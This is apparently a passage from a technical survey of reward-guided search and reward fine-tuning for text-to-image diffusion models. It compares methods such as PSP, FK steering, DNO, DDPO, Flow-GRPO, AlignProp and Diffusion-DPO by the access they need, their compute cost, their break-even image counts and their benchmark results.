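At best, PSP finds the image that best-of-8 would have chosen, with only as many model evaluations as best-of-4. PSP misses that image when the image looks poor early and is dropped. The approach suits prompts like "four wolves", where the early steps largely determine the outcome. Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains for rewards that depend on late detail, such as beauty.

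With a deterministic sampler, each seed always follows the same path, so one can run many seeds to the end once, store their intermediate scores, and test thousands of pruning schedules on those scores without generating new images. Guimarães and Perona did this and found that the best schedules tended to keep three seeds past the halfway point and finish only one, but these schedules improved little on the default.

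PSP requires intermediate states and reward scores, and it works with either kind of sampler. It also needs enough memory for the large first group, or time to process that group in batches.

### Optimizing the noise

A deterministic generator is a function M that turns noise z into an image M(z). Noise optimization treats z as the thing to improve and climbs the reward's gradient:

z ← z + η·∇r( M(z) )

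Here η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to z. Each round generates a complete image, scores it and backpropagates from the score through the reward model and all sampling steps to the noise.

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) apply this to ordinary multi-step models in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. Their method, DNO, uses a 50-step stochastic sampler and optimizes the starting noise along with the noise added at every step. The sampler reuses this noise during optimization instead of drawing it afresh. Compared with adjusting only the starting noise, DNO gives the optimizer about 50 times as many numbers to adjust, and the reward rose faster in their tests.

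The optimizer can also find noise that would practically never occur by chance. The network was not trained on such noise, so it may produce an image unrelated to the prompt. When Tang and colleagues optimized for brightness for 50 rounds with the prompt "black duck", the duck turned white.

Keeping the noise plausible is harder than it sounds. A vector of zeros has the highest probability density of any noise vector, yet nobody would ever draw it, because nearly all random vectors have a length close to the square root of their number of entries. *ReNO* therefore adds a term that favours the right length:

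K(z) = (d − 1)·log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2,

where d is the number of entries. For the 16,384 noise values that Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses for a 512 × 512 image, K is highest at a length of 128. But a vector in which every entry is 1 also has length 128. DNO's penalty would catch it. It cuts the noise into short pieces, checks that their mean is near zero and that their entries are uncorrelated, and repeats the check after random shuffles.

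Gradients can explode or vanish when they pass through many denoising steps, so *ReNO* uses one-step generators. It runs for up to 50 rounds and limits the size of the gradients. It maximizes a weighted sum of scores from ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, which makes the optimization less likely to exploit a flaw in any one of them.

DNO also has a version for rewards without gradients. It changes the noise slightly, generates the corresponding images and compares their rewards with the original's. If x′ is one of these images, the average of

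( r(x′) − r(x) )·(x′ − x)

points toward images with higher rewards. The generator's own gradient then translates this direction into a change in the noise. Lee and colleagues show that this estimate has the same basic form as the one in reinforcement learning, a reward multiplied by random noise, and suggest that training techniques such as branching could improve it.

Noise optimization needs gradients through the generator and control over the noise. It also needs reward gradients, except in DNO's second version, which uses reward scores instead. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) searches for good noise without gradients, so it needs only a way to set the noise and score the result.

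### Policy gradients: DDPO

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduces DDPO, which uses the probabilities of the individual denoising steps because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute.

With a stochastic sampler, each step draws xₜ₋₁ from a normal distribution around the network's prediction μ(xₜ), and its log-probability is simply

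log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant.

DDPO treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. The situation at each step consists of the prompt, the noise level and the noisy image, the action is the next noisy image, and the reward arrives after the last step. The program generates a batch of images, stores all intermediate states, scores the finished images and changes the weights θ in the direction

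average over images of Σₜ r(x₀)·∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ).

If the random steps produced four good wolves, the update moves the network's predictions toward those steps. The gradient runs through one denoising step at a time and never through the reward.

In this form, each batch allows only one update, because the formula assumes the images come from the current weights. To make several updates per batch, DDPO multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one and limits how far that ratio can move.

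DDPO needs only a score, so Black and colleagues could train on an image's file size after JPEG compression, which prompts can't control because captions rarely mention it. For another reward, they had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each image and used a text-similarity measure to compare the description with the prompt. They trained on up to 398 prompts together, whereas DPOK mostly trained a separate model for each prompt.

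DDPO requires writable weights, reward scores and a stochastic sampler whose intermediate states the program can store.

### Flow-GRPO and its successors

To get step probabilities from a flow model, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, use a stochastic sampler that has the same distribution of noisy images as the original at every noise level:

dx = [ v + (σₜ²/2t)·( x + (1 − t)·v ) ] dt + σₜ dw

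Here v is the network's velocity, dw is fresh random noise, and σₜ sets the amount of noise. The second term in the brackets compensates for the spread that the noise causes.

Flow-GRPO also replaces the raw reward with a comparison inside a group. For every prompt, the model generates G images, and each image's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

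For counting prompts, the reward is 1 − |objects in image − objects in prompt| / objects in prompt, so if the prompt is for four wolves, an image with three gets a reward of 0.75. A group of four images with four, three, three and two wolves has rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 and advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first image's steps more likely and the last one's less likely. If all four images have three wolves, their rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn from.

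The objective averages the following over all images and steps:

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A ) − β·KL

The ratio ρ compares a step's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that generated it. Once ρ has moved more than δ in the favoured direction, clipping removes any gain from moving it further. The KL term is proportional to the squared difference between the new and base velocities, and it keeps the model near its starting point. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that if every update uses fresh images from the current weights, ρ is always 1 and the method reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty.

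Generating the training images takes the most compute. Liu and colleagues found that rough images are good enough for training, so they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on images generated in 10 steps and kept the usual 40 steps for generating images after training.

Flow-GRPO needs the same access as DDPO and, like DDPO, gives every step of an image the same credit, even though an early step may have determined the number of wolves and a late one only their fur. Much of the later work tries to correct this. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. In their account, DenseGRPO credits each step with the change in the clean-image estimate's reward, much as FK's difference potential does. TreeGRPO branches several images from the same half-finished one, so differences in their final rewards must come from the steps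 after the branch. Another successor, *OP-GRPO* (2026), needs fewer new images because it reuses old ones and corrects for their having come from an earlier version of the model.

### Backpropagating the reward into the weights

If the reward is differentiable, reinforcement learning discards useful information. A score reveals that an image is good, while a gradient also shows which changes would make it better. DRaFT, from Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, generates an image, scores it and backpropagates through the sampling steps to the weights:

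θ ← θ + η·∇r( sample(θ, prompt, noise) )

Gradient-based reward fine-tuning uses the same update as noise optimization, but applies it to the model's weights instead of the noise for one image, so it affects all future images.

The practical obstacle is memory, because backpropagation needs the network's internal values from every step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a similar method, AlignProp, which would need about 1 terabyte of graphics memory for Stable Diffusion if it trained all the weights and stored all the internal values. Training a LoRA instead reduces the number of trainable weights from 800 million to 800,000 and the memory to about 500 gigabytes. Adding gradient checkpointing, which stores a few internal values and recomputes the others when needed, reduces the memory to 15 gigabytes.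 DRaFT also uses both techniques.

The two methods differ in how far back they propagate the gradient. Clark and colleagues found that gradients could explode over the full denoising chain, and that using only the last step gave the most reward for a given amount of computation. Their most efficient version, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it in one step, and averages the gradients over several repetitions. With two repetitions, it learned about twice as fast as the last-step version and needed around 10% more computation.

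Prabhudesai and colleagues object that backpropagating through only the last few steps may not reach the steps that determine a picture's content. Switching off their trained LoRA during early steps changed the content, while switching it off during late steps changed the details. But always backpropagating through the whole chain made their model produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Their method, AlignProp, therefore backpropagates through a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, in each update.

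The disagreement probably depends on the reward. A last-step gradient can still affect the layout because all steps share the same weights, but it contains no direct information about how an early step should have placed a fourth wolf. For colour or sharpness, the last steps may be the only ones that matter.

Both methods require writable weights, gradients through the generator and a differentiable reward. A deterministic sampler is enough. Adjoint Matching, which followed in 2024, also uses reward gradients but trains the generator to sample from the reward-tilted distribution instead of maximizing the reward. For rewards without gradients, the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes LaSRO, which trains a differentiable substitute for the reward and uses its gradients to tune one- or two-step generators.

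### Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and generates no images during training. According to Lai and colleagues, the method is appealing because reinforcement learning from preferences first trains a reward model, then needs new samples for every update, and may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The DPO loss contains the probabilities of finished images, and calculating them would require adding up all the denoising paths that could lead to each image. Diffusion-DPO avoids this by replacing the exact loss with an upper bound that needs only single denoising steps (*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, 2026). It also adds ordinary noise to the finished images instead of reconstructing the path that produced them (*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*,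 2025).

An update takes one pair, picks a random noise level, adds noise to both images and measures how well the new model and the base model predict that noise. Write E for the squared error of a prediction. In the form that *AGFSync* (2024) uses to train on pairs from AI feedback, the loss is

−log σ( −βTω·[ (E_new − E_base) on the preferred image − (E_new − E_base) on the other image ] ),

where T is the number of noise levels and ω is a weight for the chosen level. The loss falls when the new model gets better at denoising the preferred image relative to the other one.

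Suppose βTω = 100. At first the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the error on the preferred image then falls from 0.12 to 0.10 and the error on the other image stays the same, the bracket is −0.02 and the loss is 0.13. The loss would also be 0.13 if the first error rose by 0.01 and the second by 0.03, even though the model would then be worse at denoising both images.

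*ColorFLUX* (2026) describes the usual adaptation for flow models, which replaces the noise in the formula with the velocity. D3PO is closely related, but according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), it takes noisy images from the model's own denoising process instead of adding noise to finished images.

Several later methods change the approximations. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) runs the sampler backward to recover a path for each image, and *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization* supervises the individual denoising steps. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports higher scores than the original method on PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward.

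All of this requires preference pairs and the ability to change the model's weights. The images in the pairs may come from another generator, and a reward model can judge them instead of people.

### Who can use which method?

The table lists what the standard version of each method needs. The "Gradients through the generator" column shows whether a method must carry a gradient from the image back through the denoising network. Fine-tuning methods without a "yes" in that column still compute ordinary training gradients, which anyone who can change the weights can do.

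| Method | Finished images only | Intermediate states | Gradients through the generator | Writable weights | Reward scores | Reward gradients | Preference pairs | Stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | yes | – | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Reward-gradient guidance | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
| FK steering | – | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| DAS | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
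| PSP | – | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| DNO | – | noise at every step | yes | – | if no gradients | if available | – | helpful |
| ReNO | – | starting noise | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| DRaFT, AlignProp | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | – | – | – | yes | – | – | yes | – |

Best-of-n is the only method in the table available to a customer who reaches a generator only through a company's API. The customer can still choose any reward, vary the wording of the prompt and generate the candidates in parallel. The company could run FK steering or PSP on its servers and return only the winning image, which the customer would see as an ordinary image.

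Reward-gradient guidance, DAS, ReNO, DRaFT and AlignProp cannot directly use a yes/no reward, such as "are there exactly four wolves?", because its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. LaSRO learns a differentiable surrogate instead, though the generator may then exploit the surrogate's errors. DNO's gradient estimates need only scores, but they also fail if every slightly changed image gets the same score. Methods that use scores directly have a milder version of this problem. Best-of-n cannot choose among eight images that all fail, and Flow-GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every image fails. Giving partial credit for three wolves helps both methods.

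Resampling also does little with a deterministic sampler, because FK steering then only removes weak candidates and wastes computation on identical copies of the others. Making a flow model stochastic solves this but can reduce image quality. In Guimarães and Perona's experiments, strong added noise could noticeably degrade images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, so they gave FK steering the largest amount of noise that did not harm ordinary samples. PSP kept the deterministic sampler.

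## When does fine-tuning pay for itself?

Someone with the access that both families of methods need can choose between them by comparing the compute or time they require. Training happens only once, so fine-tuning requires less in total than steering once the model has produced enough images. How many images that takes depends partly on whether one measures compute or time, because a method can use a lot of compute and still return an image quickly.

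### Compute, waiting time and memory

Best-of-4 takes about four times as much compute as generating one image, but the user waits four times as long only if a single graphics card generates all four candidates. Guimarães and Perona timed best-of-n and PSP on one H200, a faster data-centre card than the A100. SDXL is a larger Stable Diffusion model from 2023. The second number in each cell is peak memory.

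| Generator | Best-of-4 | PSP | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 2.65 s, 4.3 GiB | 2.99 s, 5.3 GiB | 4.70 s, 5.3 GiB |
| SDXL | 12.48 s, 8.3 GiB | 13.74 s, 13.3 GiB | 23.90 s, 10.8 GiB |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 35.97 s, 29.9 GiB | 37.59 s, 34.9 GiB | 71.71 s, 33.9 GiB |

PSP starts with eight seeds here but runs only as many denoising steps as best-of-4. It takes about 10% longer than best-of-4 on SDXL because it also decodes and scores half-finished images. The best of the eight seeds survived the first pruning about 80% of the time, and the best of four survived the second about 90% of the time, so PSP should produce the same image as best-of-8 roughly 70% of the time. It is faster than best-of-8 but doesn't save memory, and on SDXL, which has a relatively large decoder, it needs more.

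PSP's work also divides less evenly across cards than best-of-n's. On four cards, the eight seeds need two rounds for the first quarter of the steps, and two cards are idle for the second half. The user waits about 1.25 times as long as for one image. Guimarães and Perona have large servers in mind, where idle cards can work on other users' images.

Extra GPUs help much less with noise optimization, because almost all of its passes through the generator run in sequence. DNO's sampler takes 50 steps, so 50 rounds of optimization need 2,500 forward passes and about as many backward passes. Each round also has the same memory problem as AlignProp, because the gradient has to travel back through the whole sampling chain.

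A fine-tuned model, with any LoRA merged into its weights, avoids all of these costs at sampling time.

### Why model evaluations are an incomplete measure

Most studies of steering give each method the same number of model evaluations, which leaves out the time spent on scoring. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) timed the whole process on H200 GPUs. One of its generators was the small version of Wan2.1, a video model used here for still images. Breadth-first search, a particle method closely related to FK steering, slightly beat best-of-n at large budgets when both had the same number of evaluations, but best-of-n won when both had the same amount of time, because breadth-first search repeatedly paused to score unfinished images. On FLUX.1-dev, best-of-n scored 0.60 and breadth-first search 0.44, averaged over time budgets of up to 300 seconds per prompt.

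The reward in these tests was a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, which is slow compared with ImageReward. PSP also scores unfinished images, but only twice and with ImageReward, and its overhead was 5% to 13%. Scoring unfinished images therefore adds little overhead with a fast reward model and a few checkpoints, but may be a waste of time with a slow one. Rawal and colleagues also ran the reward model on its own GPU, so their waiting times understate the total compute.

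The paper's own method, Flash-BoN, uses less compute per candidate. It generates many drafts, stopping slightly early, skipping a few of the network's layers, and at most steps extrapolating the layers' outputs from earlier steps instead of computing them. The vision-language model scores every draft, the better half go on to pairwise comparisons, and only the winner gets the remaining steps at full quality. The comparisons are necessary because the scores are whole numbers up to 10, and for more than 80% of prompts several drafts tied for first place.

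Flash-BoN took about 90 seconds on the small Wan2.1 and about 160 seconds on FLUX.1-dev to match the score that best-of-n reaches in 300 seconds. A 72-billion-parameter reward model gave worse results than the 7-billion-parameter one because it left time for fewer candidates. A 3-billion-parameter model also gave worse results than the 7-billion-parameter one, apparently because it could not separate good drafts from bad ones.

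Many generators have a distilled version that needs only a few steps and so could produce drafts with even less compute. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gave a full model and its one-step version the same starting noises and compared how the resulting images ranked on several measures. The rank correlation reached 0.80 for brightness, but in the main test it never exceeded 0.12 for CLIP, ImageReward or the aesthetic score. The one-step version can therefore help find a noise that gives a dark picture, but probably not one that gives a good picture of four wolves.

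ProxySearch uses the companion only for properties it ranks well. It generates 64 one-step images, keeps the eight closest to a requested brightness and contrast, renders those eight with the full model and picks the one with the highest reward. On FLUX, its images were 21–23% closer to the requested values than those from ordinary best-of-8, with no detectable loss in reward.

The method increases the number of model evaluations by 16%, but the time on an A100 rose by about 24%, from 186 to 230 seconds, excluding scoring. The time rose by 28% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 49% on SDXL. Each of the 64 one-step images needs its own decoding and text processing, which the count of model evaluations doesn't include.

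### What training costs

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on four A100s with AlignProp and with DDPO. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes (3.2 GPU-hours), while DDPO took about 23 hours (92 GPU-hours). These figures cover only the beginning of a useful training run, because the base model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts and AlignProp reached 3.30 after 100 epochs.

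Reinforcement learning now takes less compute than it did then. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala et al., 2026) compares its method, FDFO, with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Flow-GRPO reinforces the random noise that preceded a good image, although most of that noise had nothing to do with the reward. FDFO generates two images from the same starting noise, with small random variations along the way. It then subtracts the worse image from the better one and shifts the velocity at every step toward the difference. If the images differ mainly in one wolf's legs, the update mainly affects the legs.

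Flow-GRPO needed 19 times as many H200-hours as FDFO to reach a chosen reward level when both trained on 40-step images, and 5 times as many when both used 10 steps. Part of the gap comes from slow code in the official Flow-GRPO implementation, but FDFO was still more efficient in an estimate that removed this overhead.

The number of training images gives a rough estimate of the compute fine-tuning takes. Both methods generate 864 images per epoch. FDFO's image quality peaked at about 200 epochs, or 172,800 images, and Flow-GRPO improved until about 500 epochs, or 432,000 images. Each image takes 40 evaluations to generate without guidance, plus 40 training passes. A training pass includes a backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as three evaluations, bringing the total to about 160 evaluations per image. An ordinary 40-step image with guidance takes 80 evaluations. If that image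 takes 1.75 seconds on an A100, as in Bhatnagar's timing, fine-tuning takes about 168 GPU-hours for FDFO and 420 for Flow-GRPO, excluding the reward model.

| Method | Generator | Training cost | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 3.2 A100-hours, measured | HPSv2 score of 2.8 |
| DDPO | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | about 92 A100-hours, measured | HPSv2 score of 2.8 |
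| FDFO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | about 168 A100-hours, estimated | best image quality |
| Flow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | about 420 A100-hours, estimated | end of steady improvement |

Diffusion-DPO generates no images during training, but it can still take a lot of compute. Each preference pair takes two training passes through the new model and two evaluations of the base model, which together equal about eight evaluations. A million pairs would take as much compute as generating 100,000 ordinary guided images, not counting the work of collecting the preferences.

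Another way to save is to use each batch of training images more than once. With Flow-GRPO this tends to fail, and Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, explain why. Flow-GRPO limits each update by comparing the old and new probability of one randomly drawn step, which is a very noisy measure of how far the model has moved. For normal distributions with the same variance, the exact KL divergence is simple:

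KL = ‖μ_old − μ_new‖² / (2σ²)

Training already computes both means, so this formula adds almost no computation. Flow-DPPO blocks an update only if this divergence is above a threshold and the update would move the model further away. When each batch was used for two rounds of updates, Flow-DPPO kept improving, while the older methods levelled off or got worse.

The saving may be modest, though. Generation makes up only a quarter of the compute by the count above, so generating half as many images and using each twice saves about an eighth. The saving is larger if the reward takes a lot of compute to evaluate.

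Rawal and colleagues make each update more effective by choosing the training images more carefully. They generate 16 drafts per prompt and train on the best six and the worst two. Their version of Flow-GRPO matched the ordinary version's final score with about a tenth of the updates and a similar amount of sampling per update. The two versions' final scores were close, at 0.699 and 0.692.

### The break-even number

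Let T be the cost of training, c_search the cost of one delivered image with search, and c_tuned the cost of one image from the tuned model, all in GPU-seconds. After K images, search has cost K·c_search, and fine-tuning has cost T + K·c_tuned. The two are equal when

K = T / (c_search − c_tuned)

This comparison only makes sense if the tuned model's image is as good as the one chosen by best-of-4. For example, if the base model correctly draws four wolves in 30% of its images, best-of-4 succeeds 76% of the time, so the tuned model would have to draw four wolves in 76% of its images.

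Assume that training takes 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 seconds, and that the alternative is best-of-4 with SDXL. By the H200 timings, one SDXL image takes about 3.12 seconds, so the tuned model saves three images, or 9.36 seconds, each time:

K = 360,000 / 9.36 ≈ 38,000 images

This is a lot of images for a hobbyist, but a popular service might produce them in an hour. Averaged over a million images, the training adds only 0.36 seconds per image.

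The break-even number measures total compute. Fine-tuning shortens the wait on a single GPU from 12.5 to 3.1 seconds, starting with the first image, but hardly changes it for someone who already runs the four candidates in parallel.

With Stable Diffusion v1.5, best-of-4 took 1.99 seconds longer than generating one image on the H200. AlignProp's 3.2 hours of training would therefore save time overall after about 5,800 images, and DDPO's 92 hours after about 167,000. Both image counts are somewhat too high because the training ran on A100s, where best-of-4 would also be slower.

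A bigger problem is that the two methods do not reach the same quality. AlignProp gained only 0.06 on HPSv2 in those 3.2 hours. Guimarães and Perona raised the score from 0.257 to 0.282 by using HPSv2 to pick the best of four images from the same generator. AlignProp's scores appear to be HPSv2 scores multiplied by ten, so the best-of-four gain is about 0.25 on AlignProp's scale. Even best-of-2 would probably gain more than 0.06, and AlignProp needs about 17,000 images to break even with it.

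For FDFO, one can count model evaluations and ignore the hardware. Training takes 172,800 × 160, or about 27.6 million, evaluations. Best-of-4 with guidance takes 320 evaluations per delivered image, and the tuned model without guidance takes 40. If the results are equally good, FDFO breaks even after about 99,000 images, and Flow-GRPO after about 247,000.

Fine-tuning can save compute even for people who never search. McAllister and colleagues found that their tuned model without guidance matched the guided base model in variety and fit to the prompt, and they judged its images to be more detailed. Dropping guidance saves 40 evaluations per image, so after about 690,000 images the savings equal the compute used for FDFO's training.

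### What changes the number

Prompt difficulty matters more than anything else in the formula. If the base model draws the right number of wolves in 1% of images instead of 30%, search needs 142 candidates to succeed 76% of the time. Fine-tuning would then save as much compute as its 100 GPU-hours of training used after only about 800 images, provided that training can reach the same 76% success rate from a 1% start.

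If search on the untuned model gives better images than the tuned model does, as PSP on untuned SDXL did against a DPO-tuned SDXL, fine-tuning has no break-even point at that quality. The tuned model would also need some search to match it.

Search also takes less compute if it stops at the first success. With a yes/no check and a limit of four attempts, a prompt with a 30% success rate needs 2.5 images on average instead of four. The overall success rate is still 76%, and the break-even number rises from 38,000 to about 75,000. For an easy prompt with a 90% success rate, the average is 1.1 images and the break-even number is about a million. If a service gets mostly easy prompts and searches only when the first image fails, fine-tuning might never save enough compute to make up for the training. However, the user has to wait for each search attempt in turn.

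An expensive reward favours fine-tuning, because search pays for the reward with every delivered image and training pays for it only once. Let v be the cost of scoring one image, in model evaluations. FDFO's break-even number against best-of-4 becomes

K = 172,800 × (160 + v) / (4 × (80 + v) − 40)

If scoring an image takes no compute, the break-even point is 99,000, as before. It falls to 69,000 if scoring an image takes as much compute as generating it with guidance (v = 80), and approaches 43,000 as scoring takes still more.

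Human judgment is probably the reward that takes the most effort to collect. One of FDFO's developers compared 3,200 pairs of images in about four hours to train a model. Picking the best of four images by eye takes three comparisons, so the same 3,200 comparisons would yield about 1,070 images by search.

Using several rewards raises the break-even number of images again if each reward needs its own training run. Ten customers who each want 10,000 images for their own reward need 100,000 in total, but none of them reaches the 38,000 needed to justify a separate run. Search can switch rewards from one image to the next without extra compute. If all the customers accept the same mixture of rewards, one training run may be enough. Ping and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards at once, raising its GenEval 2 score from 12.4 to 48.1 and also improving its PickScore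 and HPSv2 scores.

A service also has to generate the images before it switches to a new base model. If it replaces its generator every month, it has to produce about 1,300 images a day to reach 38,000 before each switch, and then it has to repeat the fine-tuning.

Steering usually transfers to a new generator better than fine-tuning does, though some methods need new settings. Flash-BoN needs about three hours of calibration for each generator. When Rawal and colleagues used its FLUX.1-dev settings on the large version of Wan2.1, it lost most of its advantage over plain best-of-n.

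T should also include the runs that fail. If only one run in three produces a usable model, the 38,000 images become 115,000. Failures are common enough to plan for. Flow-DPPO's training collapsed when Ping and colleagues also blocked the updates that bring the model back toward its earlier version. In tests by McAllister and colleagues, Flow-GRPO's images had strong stripes at epoch 830 and none five epochs later, so somebody has to look at the checkpoints before choosing one.

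Steering can also require a lot of compute up front. Guimarães and Perona's search for better PSP schedules gained little, yet it took 39 H200-hours to generate and score images for just 100 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

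## Does search with an untuned model beat a preference-tuned model?

Two studies, one testing FK steering and the other PSP, found that an untuned Stable Diffusion model given four attempts follows prompts better than a preference-tuned version of the same model given one. But when both models use the same search, the tuned model scores higher on GenEval.

### Four untuned images against one tuned image

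Singhal and colleagues ran FK steering with four particles on four Stable Diffusion models. They used ImageReward to select images during the search and GenEval, which was not used in the search, to evaluate the results. The fine-tuned models they compared against were public checkpoints: Diffusion-DPO versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL, and a DDPO version of v1.4 trained using LLaVA's assessment of how well images fit their prompts. The table gives GenEval scores.

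| Model | One image | One image, tuned | Best-of-4 | FK steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.441 | 0.437 (DDPO) | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 (DPO) | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 0.510 | – | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 (DPO) | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Best-of-4, which draws four images and keeps the best, beat the tuned checkpoints by 0.05 to 0.11, and FK steering added only a little to that. On SDXL, best-of-4 accounts for 0.078 of FK steering's total gain of 0.092. FK steering also beat all three tuned checkpoints with just two particles, so tuning improved the score on this benchmark less than adding a second particle did.

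The DDPO checkpoint scored slightly below its base model. Training on LLaVA's assessment of prompt fit evidently did not improve what GenEval measures, so this row is weak evidence about how search compares with fine-tuning that works.

Search clearly did better at getting objects and colours right, but the results are closer on overall preference, which is what DPO trains for. On a separate set of prompts, best-of-4 with untuned SDXL and a single image from the DPO version both scored 0.296 on HPSv2, and FK steering scored 0.302.

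Singhal and colleagues also report that Stable Diffusion v2.1 with FK steering beats the DPO version of SDXL, which has three times as many parameters, on both quality (0.629 against 0.581) and time (9.1 seconds against 11.5). The quality difference is large, but the time comparison is less fair because the steered model ran on two A100s and SDXL on one. On a single A100, the steered model took 17.4 seconds.

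Reward-gradient guidance did much worse than search in the same study. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, it raised ImageReward from 0.19 to 0.67, but GenEval rose only from 0.44 to 0.45, and each image took 20 seconds. FK steering, the search method, reached a GenEval score of 0.54 in 8.1 seconds. Combining the two reached 0.56 but took 55 seconds.

### What people saw

GenEval is an imperfect measure, so Guimarães and Perona added human ratings. They compared search methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, giving each method the number of denoising steps needed to generate four complete images. ImageReward guided every search. One method, DSearch, is a tree search that branches from promising half-finished images.

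The raters were 249 people recruited online who had evaluated AI output before. They judged 8,295 images, one for each combination of prompt, method and generator. For each image, three raters answered whether it matched its prompt (24,885 ratings in total), and the majority answer counted. All three agreed on about 80% of the images. Raters also answered a separate question about image quality, so that an image's looks would have less influence on whether they said it matched the prompt. The table gives the share of images that the majority said matched their prompts.

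| Sampling | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| one image | 0.431 | 0.531 | 0.787 |
| best-of-4 | 0.594 | 0.682 | 0.831 |
| FK steering | 0.569 | 0.676 | 0.837 |
| DSearch | 0.514 | 0.649 | 0.824 |
| PSP | 0.624 | 0.713 | 0.841 |

The gain from search on the two older models is far too large to be chance, but the order of the search methods is less certain. Each score in the table is based on one image for each of 553 prompts and has a standard error of roughly two points. PSP leads best-of-4 by three points on SDXL and one on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On GenEval, averaged over three sets of seeds, PSP also leads on SDXL (0.645 against 0.629), but the two methods tie on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

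On SDXL, PSP gained 18 points with human raters and 12 on GenEval. The GenEval gain may be smaller because its detector missed correct images, as it often does with newer generators. ImageReward may also pick images that people find pleasing, and raters may have judged those images generously even though they answered a separate question about quality.

None of the images that people rated came from a tuned model, so their ratings support only the claim that search beats ordinary sampling. The claim that search beats preference tuning is based on automatic scores.

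### Letting the tuned model search too

Guimarães and Perona also applied search to the DPO checkpoints, with ImageReward again making the selection. Together with their results for untuned models, this gives GenEval scores for every combination of tuning and search:

| Model | One image | Best-of-4 | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, untuned | 0.434 | 0.542 | 0.574 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, DPO | 0.454 | 0.562 | 0.593 |
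| SDXL, untuned | 0.529 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| SDXL, DPO | 0.581 | 0.657 | 0.667 |

The tuned model scores higher in every column of the table, where both models use the same amount of sampling compute. The usual headline compares PSP on untuned SDXL (0.645) with one image from the DPO version (0.581), but the searched model uses about four times as much sampling compute per image.

The choice of search method can still matter more than the tuning. PSP on untuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 beats best-of-4 on the DPO version, 0.574 to 0.562, with the same number of denoising steps. On SDXL, where DPO helped more, best-of-4 on the tuned model beats PSP on the untuned one, 0.657 to 0.645.

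On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the gains from search and tuning add up almost exactly. DPO adds about 0.02 whether the user draws one image, picks the best of four or runs PSP. On SDXL, the gains overlap. DPO adds 0.052 to a single image but only 0.022 when combined with PSP. If the two gains were fully additive, PSP on the tuned SDXL would score 0.697 instead of 0.667. Some overlap is expected, because search can't correct errors that tuning has already removed.

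The FK steering results mostly agree. Steering raised the DPO version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 to 0.575, compared with 0.546 for the untuned model. For the DPO version of SDXL, Singhal and colleagues report 0.676 in their results table but 0.65 in the text. The untuned model scored 0.649, so the tuned model's advantage depends on which figure is right.

Steered SDXL scored higher on GenEval and HPSv2 with DPO than without tuning, but lower on ImageReward (1.198 against 1.298). The search used ImageReward to select these images, so their ImageReward scores partly measure how strongly the search optimized for it. In the study with human ratings, breadth-first search similarly beat PSP on ImageReward with SDXL (1.247 against 1.224) but lost on GenEval (0.636 against 0.645). When HPSv2 guided the search instead, DSearch had the highest HPSv2 score on SDXL but the lowest GenEval score of the search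 methods.

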